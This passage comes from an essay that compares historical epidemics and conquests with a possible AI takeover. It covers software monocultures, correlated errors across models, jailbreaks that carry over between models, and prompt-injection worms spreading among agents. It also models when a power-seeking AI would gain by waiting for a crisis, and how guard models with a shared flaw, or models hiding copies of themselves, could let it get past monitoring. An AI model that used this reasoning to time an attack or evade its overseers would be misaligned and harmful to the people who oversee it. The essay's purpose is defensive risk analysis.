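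Commercial products also share parts. In 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that records a program's activity, which hundreds of companies had built into their products. Meltdown, a processor flaw announced in 2018, affected computers running Windows, Linux and Apple's software. If the five systems in the example shared one component with a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all five would be exposed would be at least 2 percent, about 2,000 times the figure for unrelated systems.

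### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its program for detecting attacks. The update required the program to check 21 inputs, but the program had only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centers in several American states had trouble taking calls. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

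The 8.5 million devices were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Their failure was so disruptive because CrowdStrike's customers included many organizations that others rely on. Smallpox may have worked similarly in Mexico, since the deaths of a few rulers affected the war more than most other deaths.

The failure resembles the colonial epidemics in some ways. Nobody planned it, and it left buildings, power lines and data intact. It would also have harmed people more than AI systems, because most AI servers run Linux, which the update did not affect. That was luck, because CrowdStrike's software had crashed some Linux servers earlier the same year. AI systems have monocultures too. In 2024 the security company Wiz found a serious flaw in a tool that lets isolated programs use Nvidia's chips, and estimated that it affected more than a third of cloud environments.

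The outage did little damage to leadership and coordination. Governments kept working, and CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were running again by 29 July. An attacker would have needed to be ready on the day of the outage to exploit it.

The failure was also not contagious. Every crashed machine had received the file from CrowdStrike, so the number affected depended on how many customers downloaded it. With a worm, each infected machine attacks others.

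### When an infection stops spreading

For a worm or a disease, the key figure is the average number of others that each infected machine or person infects:

New infections = infections if everyone were vulnerable × share who are vulnerable

If an infected machine would infect five others when all of them are vulnerable, it would infect 4.5 when 90 percent are. The infection dies out once fewer than 20 percent are vulnerable, because each infected machine then infects fewer than one other on average. Dividing the machines equally among five unrelated software variants would leave 20 percent vulnerable to any single flaw, which is exactly the threshold.

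In the standard formula for the size of an epidemic, the share *z* of vulnerable machines that eventually become infected satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the number of new infections per infected machine. The formula assumes that machines come into contact at random and that nobody intervenes.

| Variants in use | Machines exposed by one flaw | New infections per machine | Share of all machines infected in the end |
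|---|---|---|---|
| One variant on 90% of machines | 90% | 4.5 | 89% |
| Two equal variants | 50% | 2.5 | 45% |
| Three equal variants | 33% | 1.7 | 23% |
| Four equal variants | 25% | 1.25 | 9% |
| Five equal variants | 20% | 1 | Usually very few |

Even two variants roughly halve the damage. But if all five variants share a faulty component, each infected machine again infects five others, and 99 percent of machines become infected.

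Five is close to the usual estimates for smallpox, but fast worms spread far more easily. Slammer chose internet addresses at random, and in its first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, each one infected another about every 12 seconds, even though fewer than one address in 50,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. A machine that kept this up for an hour would infect about 300 others, so stopping the worm through diversity alone would take about 300 unrelated software variants. In 2004 the Witty worm attacked a single company's security products, which ran on only about 12,000 vulnerable machines, and infected nearly all of them within 45 minutes.

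Diversity is therefore a weak defense against worms that can try every address on the internet. It works better against infections that spread slowly or only between machines that already communicate, such as those carried by email. Even if half the world's companies use one system and half use another, a worm that gets into a company can still infect every computer there if they all use the same system.

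### Copies of the same model

AI systems are an extreme case of monoculture. A company trains a model once, then runs many copies of the same file of numbers, the model's weights. If a certain wording makes one copy ignore its safety rules, the same wording will probably work on the others.

Copies of a model behave somewhat differently because their output is partly random, each copy works from its own instructions and conversation, and companies put different filters around them. An attack may therefore work on only some attempts, but an attacker can practice on one copy and expect similar results from the rest.

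People are more varied. In a 2025 phishing study, Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. About 2 percent clicked the link in the least successful message, which asked them to update a password, while about 31 percent clicked the link in the most successful one, about a change to the vacation policy. Even that message failed on most of the staff, and an attacker who had practiced on one employee would have learned little about the next.

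An experiment on "subliminal learning" comes closer to Black's hypothesis. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They trained a second model on the numbers, which never mentioned owls. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before the training. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, much as Black thought a virus would lose its advantage in a host with different HLA types.

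### Weaknesses that different models share

Using models from several companies should help, but they may not be different enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even across companies.

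Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that models graded answers more leniently when the answers came from models similar to themselves.

These results probably overstate the number of shared flaws. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so people and models alike choose them more often. When the official answer is wrong, the best models may all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But there are good reasons to expect real overlap, since companies train their models on much of the same internet text, with similar methods, and sometimes on other models' output.

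Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. Andy Zou and colleagues showed this in 2023 with strings of text developed on freely available models. The strings worked more than 80 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou's team suggested that one of the freely available models resembled GPT-3.5 because its makers had trained it on ChatGPT's output. Those models are now old, but a public competition in 2025 had a similar result. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email, to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

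### Instructions that spread between agents

AI agents sometimes follow instructions in the messages and web pages they read. If the text includes an instruction to pass it on, it can spread like a computer worm. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with AI email assistants in a test setting. A message could make an assistant leak data and copy the harmful text into its own emails.

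Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated a much larger outbreak the same year in their paper *Agent Smith*. They gave one agent an image designed to make it misbehave and share the image, then let up to a million agents talk in pairs. Almost all were infected after about 30 rounds. Reaching a million would have taken 20 rounds even if every infected agent had infected a new one each round, so little slowed the infection down. They also worked out a threshold below which the infection dies out because agents recover faster than they infect others.

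The simulation was a monoculture because every agent ran the same model. Real agents use several models, and most don't exchange messages with random agents. If five unrelated models were in equal use, a harmful message that worked on only one of them would fail in four out of five conversations between random agents. But if 60 percent of agents were vulnerable because their models shared a weakness, an infected agent that reached five others would still infect three on average.

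### Which side is more uniform

Individual AI systems are much more alike than individual people. Even if Black was right that Native Americans had unusually similar immune genes, they differed far more in those genes than copies of a model differ in their weights. By itself, this uniformity would be a weakness for an AI attacker, because people who held a copy of the attacking model could search it for a flaw, and an attack that worked on their copy might disable thousands of others.

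The attacker could reduce the risk by retraining its copies to make them different, but they might then find it harder to work together. Identical copies presumably want the same things and can predict what the others will do, and retraining might change what they want.

People's computers are also less uniform than a single model's copies, though they share many components. This variety would offer less protection if most governments and companies used the same two or three models to watch their networks, write their software and check the work of other AI systems. An attacker could then get past their defenses by fooling those models, even though human bodies and judgment would vary as much as before.

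Adding models would help only to the extent that their errors were independent. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of attacks. If three models' errors were independent, 0.1 percent of attacks would get past all three. If the second model missed half of the attacks that got past the first, and the third missed half of those that got past both, 2.5 percent would get past all three, or 25 times as many. With three copies of the same model, the figure might be nearly 10 percent.

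The outcome would also depend on which model the attacker ran on. If it ran on the same model as the guards, both sides would share any flaw in that model, and whoever exploited it first would have the advantage. But the guards might also share the attacker's aims and deliberately let it through. If the attacker ran on a different model without the flaw, people would be in much the same position as the Aztecs facing smallpox, because most of their defenses would share a weakness that the attacker lacked.

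A flaw shared by the models used as guards is the closest that software uniformity comes to a full analogue of the epidemics. The attacker would not have created the weakness, and using it would leave power stations and data centers intact. It could also badly disrupt coordination if officials relied on the models for information. However, smallpox killed without any help from Cortés, whereas the flaw would do no harm until an attacker found it and planned a way to exploit it. The monoculture would therefore make an attack more effective without removing the need for one.

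Unlike the Aztecs, defenders can choose how much of a shared vulnerability to accept. They can use models that differ in training data, not just in brand name, and keep some checks that don't involve AI, such as requiring two people to approve a change to the power grid. These precautions cost money every year, and most of the benefit goes to others. Running a second operating system in 2003 had the same drawbacks, and few companies did it.

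## Pandemics, disasters and wars that weaken defenders beforehand

Unlike a software flaw, an earthquake or a war does damage whether or not anyone is waiting to exploit it. A crisis that AI systems neither cause nor plan is therefore the closest match to an epidemic that arrived before the invader. It can create a window of vulnerability, when defenders are less able to notice or resist an attack. How much this adds to the risk of a takeover depends on how severe a crisis must be to make a takeover easier, and on how often crises that severe occur.

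### How bad a crisis has to be

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that disorder like the Inca civil war is common, and that rebellions and wars between great powers can also produce local factions willing to join an outsider. Barnett replied that the Inca crisis was extreme, citing an estimate that the epidemic had killed 60 to 90 percent of the population. That estimate is hard to defend for the years before Pizarro, when the best-documented damage came from a disputed succession.

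Counts of armed conflicts seem to support Kokotajlo. According to *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data program, states fought in 65 conflicts in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Thirteen of these were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, and eight of the 65 were between states. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports fighting in 49 countries but counts only six conflicts between states, so that number depends on definitions.

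But that leaves about three quarters of the world's countries without an armed conflict on their territory. Pizarro had to defeat only one empire, so one civil war was enough. A war in Sudan does little to distract the people who would notice an AI system misbehaving in California. An attacker that only needs an ally or a base can always find disorder somewhere, but disorder that weakens most of the major powers at once is much rarer. Kokotajlo could answer that one conquest leads to the next, as it did for Cortés, but Cortés found his first important ally a few days' march from the capital he wanted to take.

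Modern states also replace their leaders more easily than the Aztecs or Incas could. In April 2010 a plane crash near Smolensk in Russia killed Poland's president, the head of its central bank, the chief of its general staff and the commanders of its army, navy and air force. The speaker of parliament became acting president the same day, deputies took over the military posts, and Poland held an election that summer. Poland wasn't under attack, so this isn't a full test, but it suggests that killing a state's leaders wouldn't seriously weaken it unless the crisis also disrupted the procedure for replacing them or left their successors with more emergencies than they could handle.

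### How often crises happen

The best estimates of frequency are for pandemics. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, fitted a curve to it, and combined the curve with the number of outbreaks recorded between 2000 and 2019. They estimated that a pandemic at least as intense as Covid-19 should now occur about once every 59 years, or with a 1.7 percent chance each year.

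Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* rounds this to 2 percent and adds that someone born in 2000 would have had a 38 percent chance of living through such a pandemic by now. But Marani and colleagues calculated the 38 percent for a full century and for a pandemic eight times as intense, which is what they thought Covid-19 might have been without lockdowns and other measures. For a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 actually was, a return time of 59 years implies a chance of about 82 percent over a century.

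Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, used simulated outbreaks instead of a historical curve and estimated 2 to 3 percent a year. They call their estimates a lower bound because they left out several kinds of disease, laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. Devex's *How might probability inform policy on pandemics* reports a slightly higher earlier estimate from Madhav's company, 22 to 28 percent over ten years. The two methods agree well, though both apply to a pandemic that did little damage to governments.

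At the high end of Marani and colleagues' curve, a pandemic ten times as intense is only about five times less frequent. They estimate that a pandemic like the 1918 influenza can now be expected about once every 400 years. Extending the curve to one that killed a fifth of humanity in a year, roughly the share smallpox killed in central Mexico, gives about one every 5,000 years. That figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because no epidemic in their data was nearly that severe and the Black Death falls outside the period they studied. They also warn that environmental change could triple the frequency of extreme epidemics in the coming decades.

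*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, an average of one new war every 1.91 years. Most were small or short, and 79 percent ended within two years. Only two were world wars, which implies a rate of about 1.1 percent a year, though this is based on very little data. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that the likelihood of a large war has not changed in 200 years, despite the relative peace since 1945. Coulson, in *Likelihood of Major War*, attributes disagreement about this partly to differing definitions and measures of conflict.

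In 2022 the volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption this century on the scale of Tambora's in 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America the next year, at one in six. The United States Geological Survey has estimated a 72 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. Such an earthquake would be a regional disaster, but several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

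| Crisis | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more | 4% | 35% |
| Pandemic like Covid-19 (Madhav and colleagues) | 2–3% | 18–26% |
| Pandemic like Covid-19 (Marani and colleagues) | 1.7% | 16% |
| World war, at the rate since 1823 | 1.1% | 11% |
| Pandemic like 1918 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Eruption like Tambora | 0.2% | 2% |
| Pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity in a year | 0.02% | 0.2% |

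Together, Covid-like pandemics, world wars and large eruptions give a 3 to 4 percent chance each year of a crisis that strains most of the world at once. If each crisis lasts two or three years, the world spends very roughly a tenth of its time in one. That is close to the made-up 10 percent used earlier to illustrate the discount formula, and far below the 80 percent used there for Kokotajlo's view that times of chaos are common. He may be right about local disorder, but global crises are uncommon enough that a conquest helped by one should still be discounted.

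### What patience is worth

How much an attacker gains by waiting for a crisis depends on how long it can afford to wait. If crises arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

P(at least one crisis) = 1 − e^(−crises per year × years of waiting)

At 0.02 crises a year, roughly the rate for a pandemic like Covid-19, the chance of at least one crisis in ten years is about 18 percent. If a much looser definition of a serious crisis gave a rate of 0.2 a year (an invented figure), the chance would be about 18 percent in a single year. Being able to wait ten years instead of one therefore raises an attacker's chance of encountering a crisis by as much as a tenfold increase in the frequency of crises would.

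Few attackers could count on ten years, though. Besides the risks of discovery and of a faster rival, an AI system's developer might retrain or replace it. If these things also happen at a steady rate, the chance that a crisis comes before the attacker loses its opportunity is

P(crisis comes first) = crises per year ÷ (crises per year + losses of opportunity per year)

| Average time before the attacker loses its chance | 0.02 crises a year | 0.2 crises a year |
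|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 9% |
| 2 years | 4% | 29% |
| 10 years | 17% | 67% |
| 50 years | 50% | 91% |

Waiting for a crisis is worthwhile only if the crisis would improve the attacker's odds by more than the delay reduces them. Suppose an attack has the invented success rates used earlier, 50 percent in a crisis and 10 percent without one, and the attacker gets no warning before it loses its chance. It should then wait only if there is more than a 20 percent chance that a crisis comes first. If crises occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, the attacker would have to expect to keep its chance for more than twelve and a half years. At 0.2 a year, it would have to expect to keep it for more than fifteen months.

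AI models have so far been in use only briefly. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. By these numbers, a power-seeking model that expected to last two years would do better to attack at once than to wait for a pandemic, and would meet a crisis only by coincidence. It might still wait if it expected its successors to share its aims, if it had hidden a copy of itself where its developer couldn't reach it, or if it was gaining access and abilities faster than the defenders were improving. An attacker in any of these positions has much more to gain from crises, because replacing one model would not end its chance of taking over.

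### What crises do to defenders

Covid-19 put hospitals and officials under severe strain. Hospitals in England postponed routine operations for months. American officials relaxed checks to pay unemployment benefits quickly, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud had cost $100 billion to $135 billion.

Criminals attacked some of the most overloaded institutions. In March 2020 a cyberattack forced the university hospital in Brno, which housed one of the Czech Republic's Covid testing laboratories, to shut down its computer network and postpone operations. In May 2021 criminals locked much of the Irish health service's network, eight weeks after breaking in. Security software detected signs of the intrusion during those weeks, but nobody followed them up properly. An independent review mostly blamed old and fragmented computer systems, which the pandemic had not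 caused.

The evidence is mixed on whether the pandemic made everyone easier to attack. Microsoft reported in June 2020 that criminals had mainly reworded existing scams to mention the virus, and that the total amount of malicious software it detected had hardly changed. Russian intelligence did run one of the most successful spying operations on record during the pandemic. From March 2020 it sent hidden code to as many as 18,000 organizations through updates to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks, and nobody noticed until December. The pandemic may have distracted the defenders, but the spies had broken into SolarWinds in 2019, before the pandemic, and similar operations have gone unnoticed in quieter years.

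The pandemic also made people adopt technology before they had examined it. The video service Zoom went from about 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020. It told users that their calls had end-to-end encryption, which would have stopped even Zoom from listening, but Zoom held the keys. Governments and schools were already relying on the service when this became widely known. A hidden flaw in software that spreads this quickly would give an attacker access to many organizations within weeks.

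A disaster on a smaller scale can disable local government almost completely, though not for long. When Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans in August 2005, police lost most of their radio and telephone links, and many officers failed to report for duty. Within about two weeks, however, some 70,000 troops were in the region. An attacker trying to exploit the collapse would have had a few days before facing far more armed people than the city normally contains.

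Crises strengthen defenders in other ways. Governments take on emergency powers, and during Covid-19 many closed borders and directed factories within weeks, which they would have struggled to do in normal times. People also watch for trouble and help each other. In March 2020, security specialists set up the CTI League, a volunteer group that helped protect hospitals from cyberattacks and soon had more than a thousand members. The Aztecs had little chance to help each other in 1520, when whole households fell ill together, but in most modern disasters most people are still healthy enough to help.

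Researchers disagree about whether disasters lead to civil war. Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts (2008) studied 187 countries and territories from 1950 to 2000 and found that natural disasters raised the risk of violent civil conflict, particularly in poorer countries with high inequality, slow growth and governments that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. Rune Slettebak (2012) found that countries hit by climate-related disasters, such as storms and floods, had a lower risk of civil war. He thought this fitted older sociological research, which found that people tend to unite after a disaster. The two studies cover different disasters and control for different variables, so both findings could be right for the cases studied.

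How a disaster affects a war depends a lot on the politics beforehand. The tsunami of December 2004 struck two regions with long-running separatist wars. In Aceh, Indonesia, where it killed far more people than in Sri Lanka, the rebels and the government signed a peace agreement the following August. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarreled over how to distribute the aid, and full-scale war resumed in 2006.

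Coups are closer to an AI takeover, since a small group seizes a state from inside. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that coups are much more common in poor countries, in slow-growing economies and in places that have had one before, so a crisis that damages the economy should make them more likely. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan between August 2020 and October 2021, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed the effects of Covid-19 among the causes of what he called an "epidemic" of coups. But all four countries had had coups before the pandemic, and no rich democracy had one during it. A crisis seems to endanger weak governments more than strong ones.

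### Double catastrophes

One disaster can disable the protection against another. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and the plant's diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of them. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Reactors 5 and 6 survived because one generator stood on higher ground and did not need seawater for cooling.

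*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a global version, in which people hold back warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so the spraying has to continue. If it stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly toward the level they would have reached without it, by about 2°C per decade in some simulations. Governments would therefore have strong reason to keep spraying, but a pandemic or nuclear war could leave them unable to. The rapid warming would then hit survivors who were already struggling to grow food, and Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction.

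In Baum and colleagues' analysis, the severity of the first disaster matters less than how widely countries share the safeguard. If one country does all the spraying, a local epidemic or an economic collapse could stop it, although other countries could then step in. If a broad coalition does it, and many members could carry on alone, they think that even the Second World War, or the First World War combined with the influenza of 1918, would not have stopped it, because both left the United States and other countries with working industries.

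Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that such a failure would be fairly easy to prevent. About 92 percent of the particles would still be in place a month after spraying stopped, and temperatures would respond slowly, so people would have months to repair the system or start a backup. With spare aircraft and an agreement among a few powerful countries, the system should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes. Estrada et al. (2026) object in *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* that optimistic views like this overlook the damage that very fast warming could do. Their objection is a reason to expect more harm if the system fails, but it doesn't make failure more likely.

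Wars have weakened defenses against disease. Madhav and colleagues point to the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 in North Kivu, a conflict zone in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Fighting can drive people from their homes, destroy clinics and stop health workers from tracing infections, so a disease spreads for longer before anyone responds. Once an emergency ends, governments tend to neglect preparations for the next one.

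The safeguards against an AI takeover include the people and programs that monitor AI systems, and these are more vulnerable than the spraying system in both respects. Monitoring stops as soon as the staff or servers do, whereas the protection from spraying lasted for months. Monitoring is also concentrated, since each AI company does most of it for its own models. A strong earthquake in the Bay Area would be a far smaller disaster than a world war, but it could keep many of the relevant people busy for days, while the models would run normally in data centers elsewhere.

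AI companies can set up their models to stop when the monitoring does, an option Fukushima's operators lacked because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. An earthquake that cut off the monitoring would then interrupt a service but create no opening for an attack. But hospitals, banks and rescue services might be relying on those models, and in a disaster they would press the company to keep the models running.

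### When people hand over the decisions

If no AI system is ready to take advantage of a crisis, the world recovers as it did from the pandemic. An AI system that is ready might break into networks while security staff are away, or offer help to a government that is losing a war, but it would still have to act against people's wishes and risk discovery. It could avoid much of that risk if people chose to give AI systems more authority because they could not cope without them, much as the chieftains of Chalco turned to Cortés when smallpox killed their lord.

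People have already given software more authority in emergencies. In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without a human check. It removed more than 11 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. It reversed about half of the removals that users appealed, compared with about a quarter before. By September it was bringing the reviewers back. That summer, because exams could not be held, England's exam regulator set grades with a statistical formula that lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level results teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the formula after four days of protest.

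In both cases people took the decisions back, which is encouraging. The mistakes were easy to see, the people they hurt complained, and human reviewers and teachers were available to replace the software. Neither program was trying to keep its position. A capable, power-seeking AI system would presumably make fewer obvious mistakes, and the people it had replaced might have moved to other jobs by the time anyone wanted them back.

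Wars put more pressure on people to delegate. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, so developers have built drones whose software steers the last part of the flight. An army that gave up this software would lose more drones and hit fewer targets, and it can't expect its enemy to give it up too. The fictional officials in *AI 2027* hand over their planning for a similar reason, without any pandemic or disaster.

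Authority handed over in this way meets the tests for an analogue better than a crisis that only distracts people. The AI system does not have to plan the emergency, power stations and data centers can survive it intact, and people consent to the system taking the lead. But the system would have to be competent and trusted before the crisis began, since officials in a hurry tend to rely on what they already use. Most of the risk would come from decisions made before the crisis about which systems to install.

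Governments could limit the danger by setting an expiry date for any emergency authority they give to AI systems, but this helps only if someone is willing to let it lapse. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. It expires every year unless the president renews it, and every president since has renewed it.

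## How disease asymmetries wore off, and whether an AI advantage would

Part of the advantage that smallpox gave the Spaniards was gone before they had finished conquering Mexico. People who survived the outbreak in Tenochtitlan were as safe from the disease as Cortés's men, so the two sides had much the same immunity when the siege began the following May. The immunity gap lasted a couple of months in any one town, but it affected the rest of the war because the disease had killed Cuitláhuac and the lords whose successors Cortés had chosen.

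Defenders usually adapt to a new threat in the end. This helps them only if they adapt before the contest is over.

### From epidemic to childhood disease

Survivors of smallpox don't pass their immunity on to their children, so the disease could return once there were enough people who had never had it. It was back in central Mexico by the late 1530s. Over time it became mainly a disease of the young, as it was in Spain, and healthy adults could nurse them. The native population still kept falling, because immunity to smallpox didn't protect people from measles or the two cocoliztli epidemics. It probably reached its lowest point in the first half of the seventeenth century, about a hundred years after the conquest, and then grew slowly.

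In small, scattered populations, smallpox died out between epidemics and immunity lapsed, as it had in Iceland before 1707. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tribal Fever* describes an epidemic that crossed the North American plains in the late eighteenth century and killed as many as two thirds of the people it reached. By the 1830s the Mandan and their neighbors on the upper Missouri River had largely lost their immunity. In 1837 a steamboat carrying infected people brought the virus back. Of some 1,600 to 2,000 Mandan, probably fewer than 150 survived.

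A population loses its protection as immune survivors die and newborns replace them. If everyone who survives an epidemic is immune and 3 percent of the population is replaced this way each year, the share still immune after *t* years is roughly 0.97^*t*. That share falls to 54 percent after 20 years and 18 percent after 56 years, which is about the interval between the two epidemics on the upper Missouri.

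### Who got the vaccine

In 1798 the English doctor Edward Jenner published a way to prevent smallpox by infecting people with cowpox, a mild related disease. *The World's First Immunization Campaign* (Mark and Rigau-Pérez, 2009) describes how Spain took the vaccine to its colonies. Francisco Xavier de Balmis, a military surgeon, sailed from Corunna on 30 November 1803 with a small medical staff and 22 orphaned boys. The staff kept the vaccine alive during the crossing by passing it from one boy's arm to the next.

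Balmis's party vaccinated at least 100,000 people in Mexico between June 1804 and February 1805, perhaps a fifth of those who could have benefited. That is a better result than it seems, because the vaccinators had to leave some people unvaccinated to keep passing the vaccine on. His deputy, José Salvany, led a second party through the Andes and reported nearly 200,000 vaccinations in Peru by March 1809.

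The staff often made a point of visiting small, mostly native villages. But there are no complete figures by race or class, so historians can't tell how much of the vaccine reached the people smallpox had hurt most. Some of those people didn't want to be vaccinated. When an official in Mexico City brought in twenty native women and pressed them to have their children vaccinated, the mothers went straight to an apothecary for an antidote. Villagers in northern Peru accused Salvany of being the Antichrist.

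Balmis trained local doctors and set up boards to preserve the vaccine, but the government had little money to support them, and many boards did not survive the wars of independence. He returned to Mexico in 1810, partly to reintroduce the vaccine in places that had lost it. The king's officials had supported the original expedition partly because they expected healthier native subjects to bring in more revenue, an interest Spain also had in 1576, when it had no vaccine.

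The United States used vaccination more selectively. Congress passed the Indian Vaccination Act in May 1832 and provided $12,000. The government was planning to move another 72,000 Native Americans west, into country where smallpox was spreading, and Pearson (2003), in *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease*, argues that the program served this removal policy. Doctors had vaccinated at least 17,045 people by February 1833. Pearson estimates the total by about 1840 at between 38,745 and 54,416, but both figures are less certain than they look. The lower one includes 8,238 people counted from a census rather than from doctors' reports, and the upper one is the available money divided by an average cost of 27 cents per person.

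The secretary of war, Lewis Cass, ordered that no surgeon go farther up the Missouri than the Mandan, and preferably no farther than the Arikara. Pearson found no evidence that doctors vaccinated the Mandan, Arikara, Hidatsa, Cree, Blackfeet or Assiniboine. In 1837 a steamboat carried smallpox to the tribes Cass had left out. One historian has blamed their exclusion on delays and a shortage of vaccine, but delays are a weak explanation, since the commissioner of Indian affairs refused the local agent's request to resume the work the next year. Another historian thought these tribes no longer mattered to the fur trade. Pearson gives more weight to politics, because the United States had accused the Mandan, Arikara and Hidatsa of hostile acts in its treaties with them. North Dakota Studies' *Smallpox Among Indian Tribes* also reports that Cass chose tribes that were friendly, economically important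 or about to be removed.

Cortés took Tenochtitlan a little over two years after he landed in Mexico. The vaccine arrived 283 years later.

### When fevers protected the defenders

McNeill's *Mosquito Empires* explains how yellow fever and malaria, which came to the Caribbean from Africa with the slave trade, protected Spain's colonies there from its European rivals. Many local people had survived yellow fever in childhood and were immune for life, while soldiers newly arrived from Europe had no immunity. The Spanish fortified their main ports and relied heavily on local recruits. If they held out for two months, they could expect disease to destroy the besiegers.

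In 1741 the British admiral Edward Vernon brought about 29,000 men to attack Cartagena, on the coast of what is now Colombia. Within a few months 22,000 of them were dead, almost all from disease. The people of the Spanish colonies were unaffected.

Yellow fever and malaria also kept Europeans from conquering most of West Africa. In an average year between 1817 and 1836, almost half the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died. French chemists isolated the malaria drug quinine in 1820, but Europeans took decades to learn to use it well. More than a quarter of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger River in 1841 died. In 1854 William Baikie, a naval doctor, gave his men quinine as a preventive on another voyage up the Niger, and all the Europeans survived.

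Quinine was not enough if an army organized its medical care badly. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, disease killed more than 5,000 of its soldiers and combat killed about 25. Quinine also did nothing against yellow fever, which armies could control only after American doctors in Cuba confirmed in 1900 that mosquitoes carry it. McNeill thinks mosquito control is partly why the United States could acquire a Caribbean empire when it did.

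Adaptation sometimes favors the attackers. In these places the defenders had an advantage for centuries but lost it within a few decades because the attackers learned.

Historians disagree about whether resistance to yellow fever was only acquired or also inherited. McNeill thinks West Africans probably inherited some, because the virus has been in the region for at least 3,000 years, though his argument doesn't depend on it. *The Question of Racial Immunity to Yellow Fever in History and Historiography* (2015) rejects the idea of inherited resistance. During the 1793 epidemic in Philadelphia, the physician Benjamin Rush urged black residents to nurse the sick because he believed they were immune. About 240 black residents died, or 10 percent of those counted in the last census, compared with 7 percent of the city's whole population. In New Orleans in 1853, the risk depended on whether people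 were native to the city, not on their race.

The evidence favors acquired rather than inherited immunity to yellow fever in West Africa. More recent outbreaks there killed between a fifth and a half of recorded patients, while major American epidemics had typically killed about a fifth. Both sets of figures are too high because health workers often miss mild cases, but they show no sign of strong inherited protection. By contrast, one copy of the sickle cell gene reduces the risk of severe malaria by about 90 percent.

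### Vaccines and software repairs

If an AI system released a pathogen, people would need a vaccine much sooner than the Aztecs' descendants got theirs. Covid-19 vaccines took nearly a year to develop. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days.

Even 100 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. If cases double every three days, as they did in some places in early 2020, 100 days allows 33 doublings, enough in theory to turn one case into 8.6 billion. Real epidemics slow down well before that, but people would still need to detect the disease early, keep apart until the vaccine was ready, and then distribute it. By the end of 2021, nearly 60 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, but fewer than 10 percent of those in low-income countries had.

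Once programmers remove a flaw from the original code, all later copies lack it, whereas vaccination has to be repeated for every child. However, machines remain exposed if their owners don't install the update. New code also brings new flaws, much as births add people without immunity.

AI tools can help find flaws and write repairs, but finding them faster is not enough. If flaws arrive and get fixed at steady rates, the number of known flaws awaiting repair is

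Open flaws = flaws found per month × average months to repair

If AI tools found ten times as many flaws and halved the repair time, five times as many known flaws would be awaiting repair at any given time. Defenders would benefit later if the old flaws began to run out, but until then an attacker that learned about the unrepaired flaws would have more to choose from.

### Attack skill and repair speed

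In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. No earlier model had finished it. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

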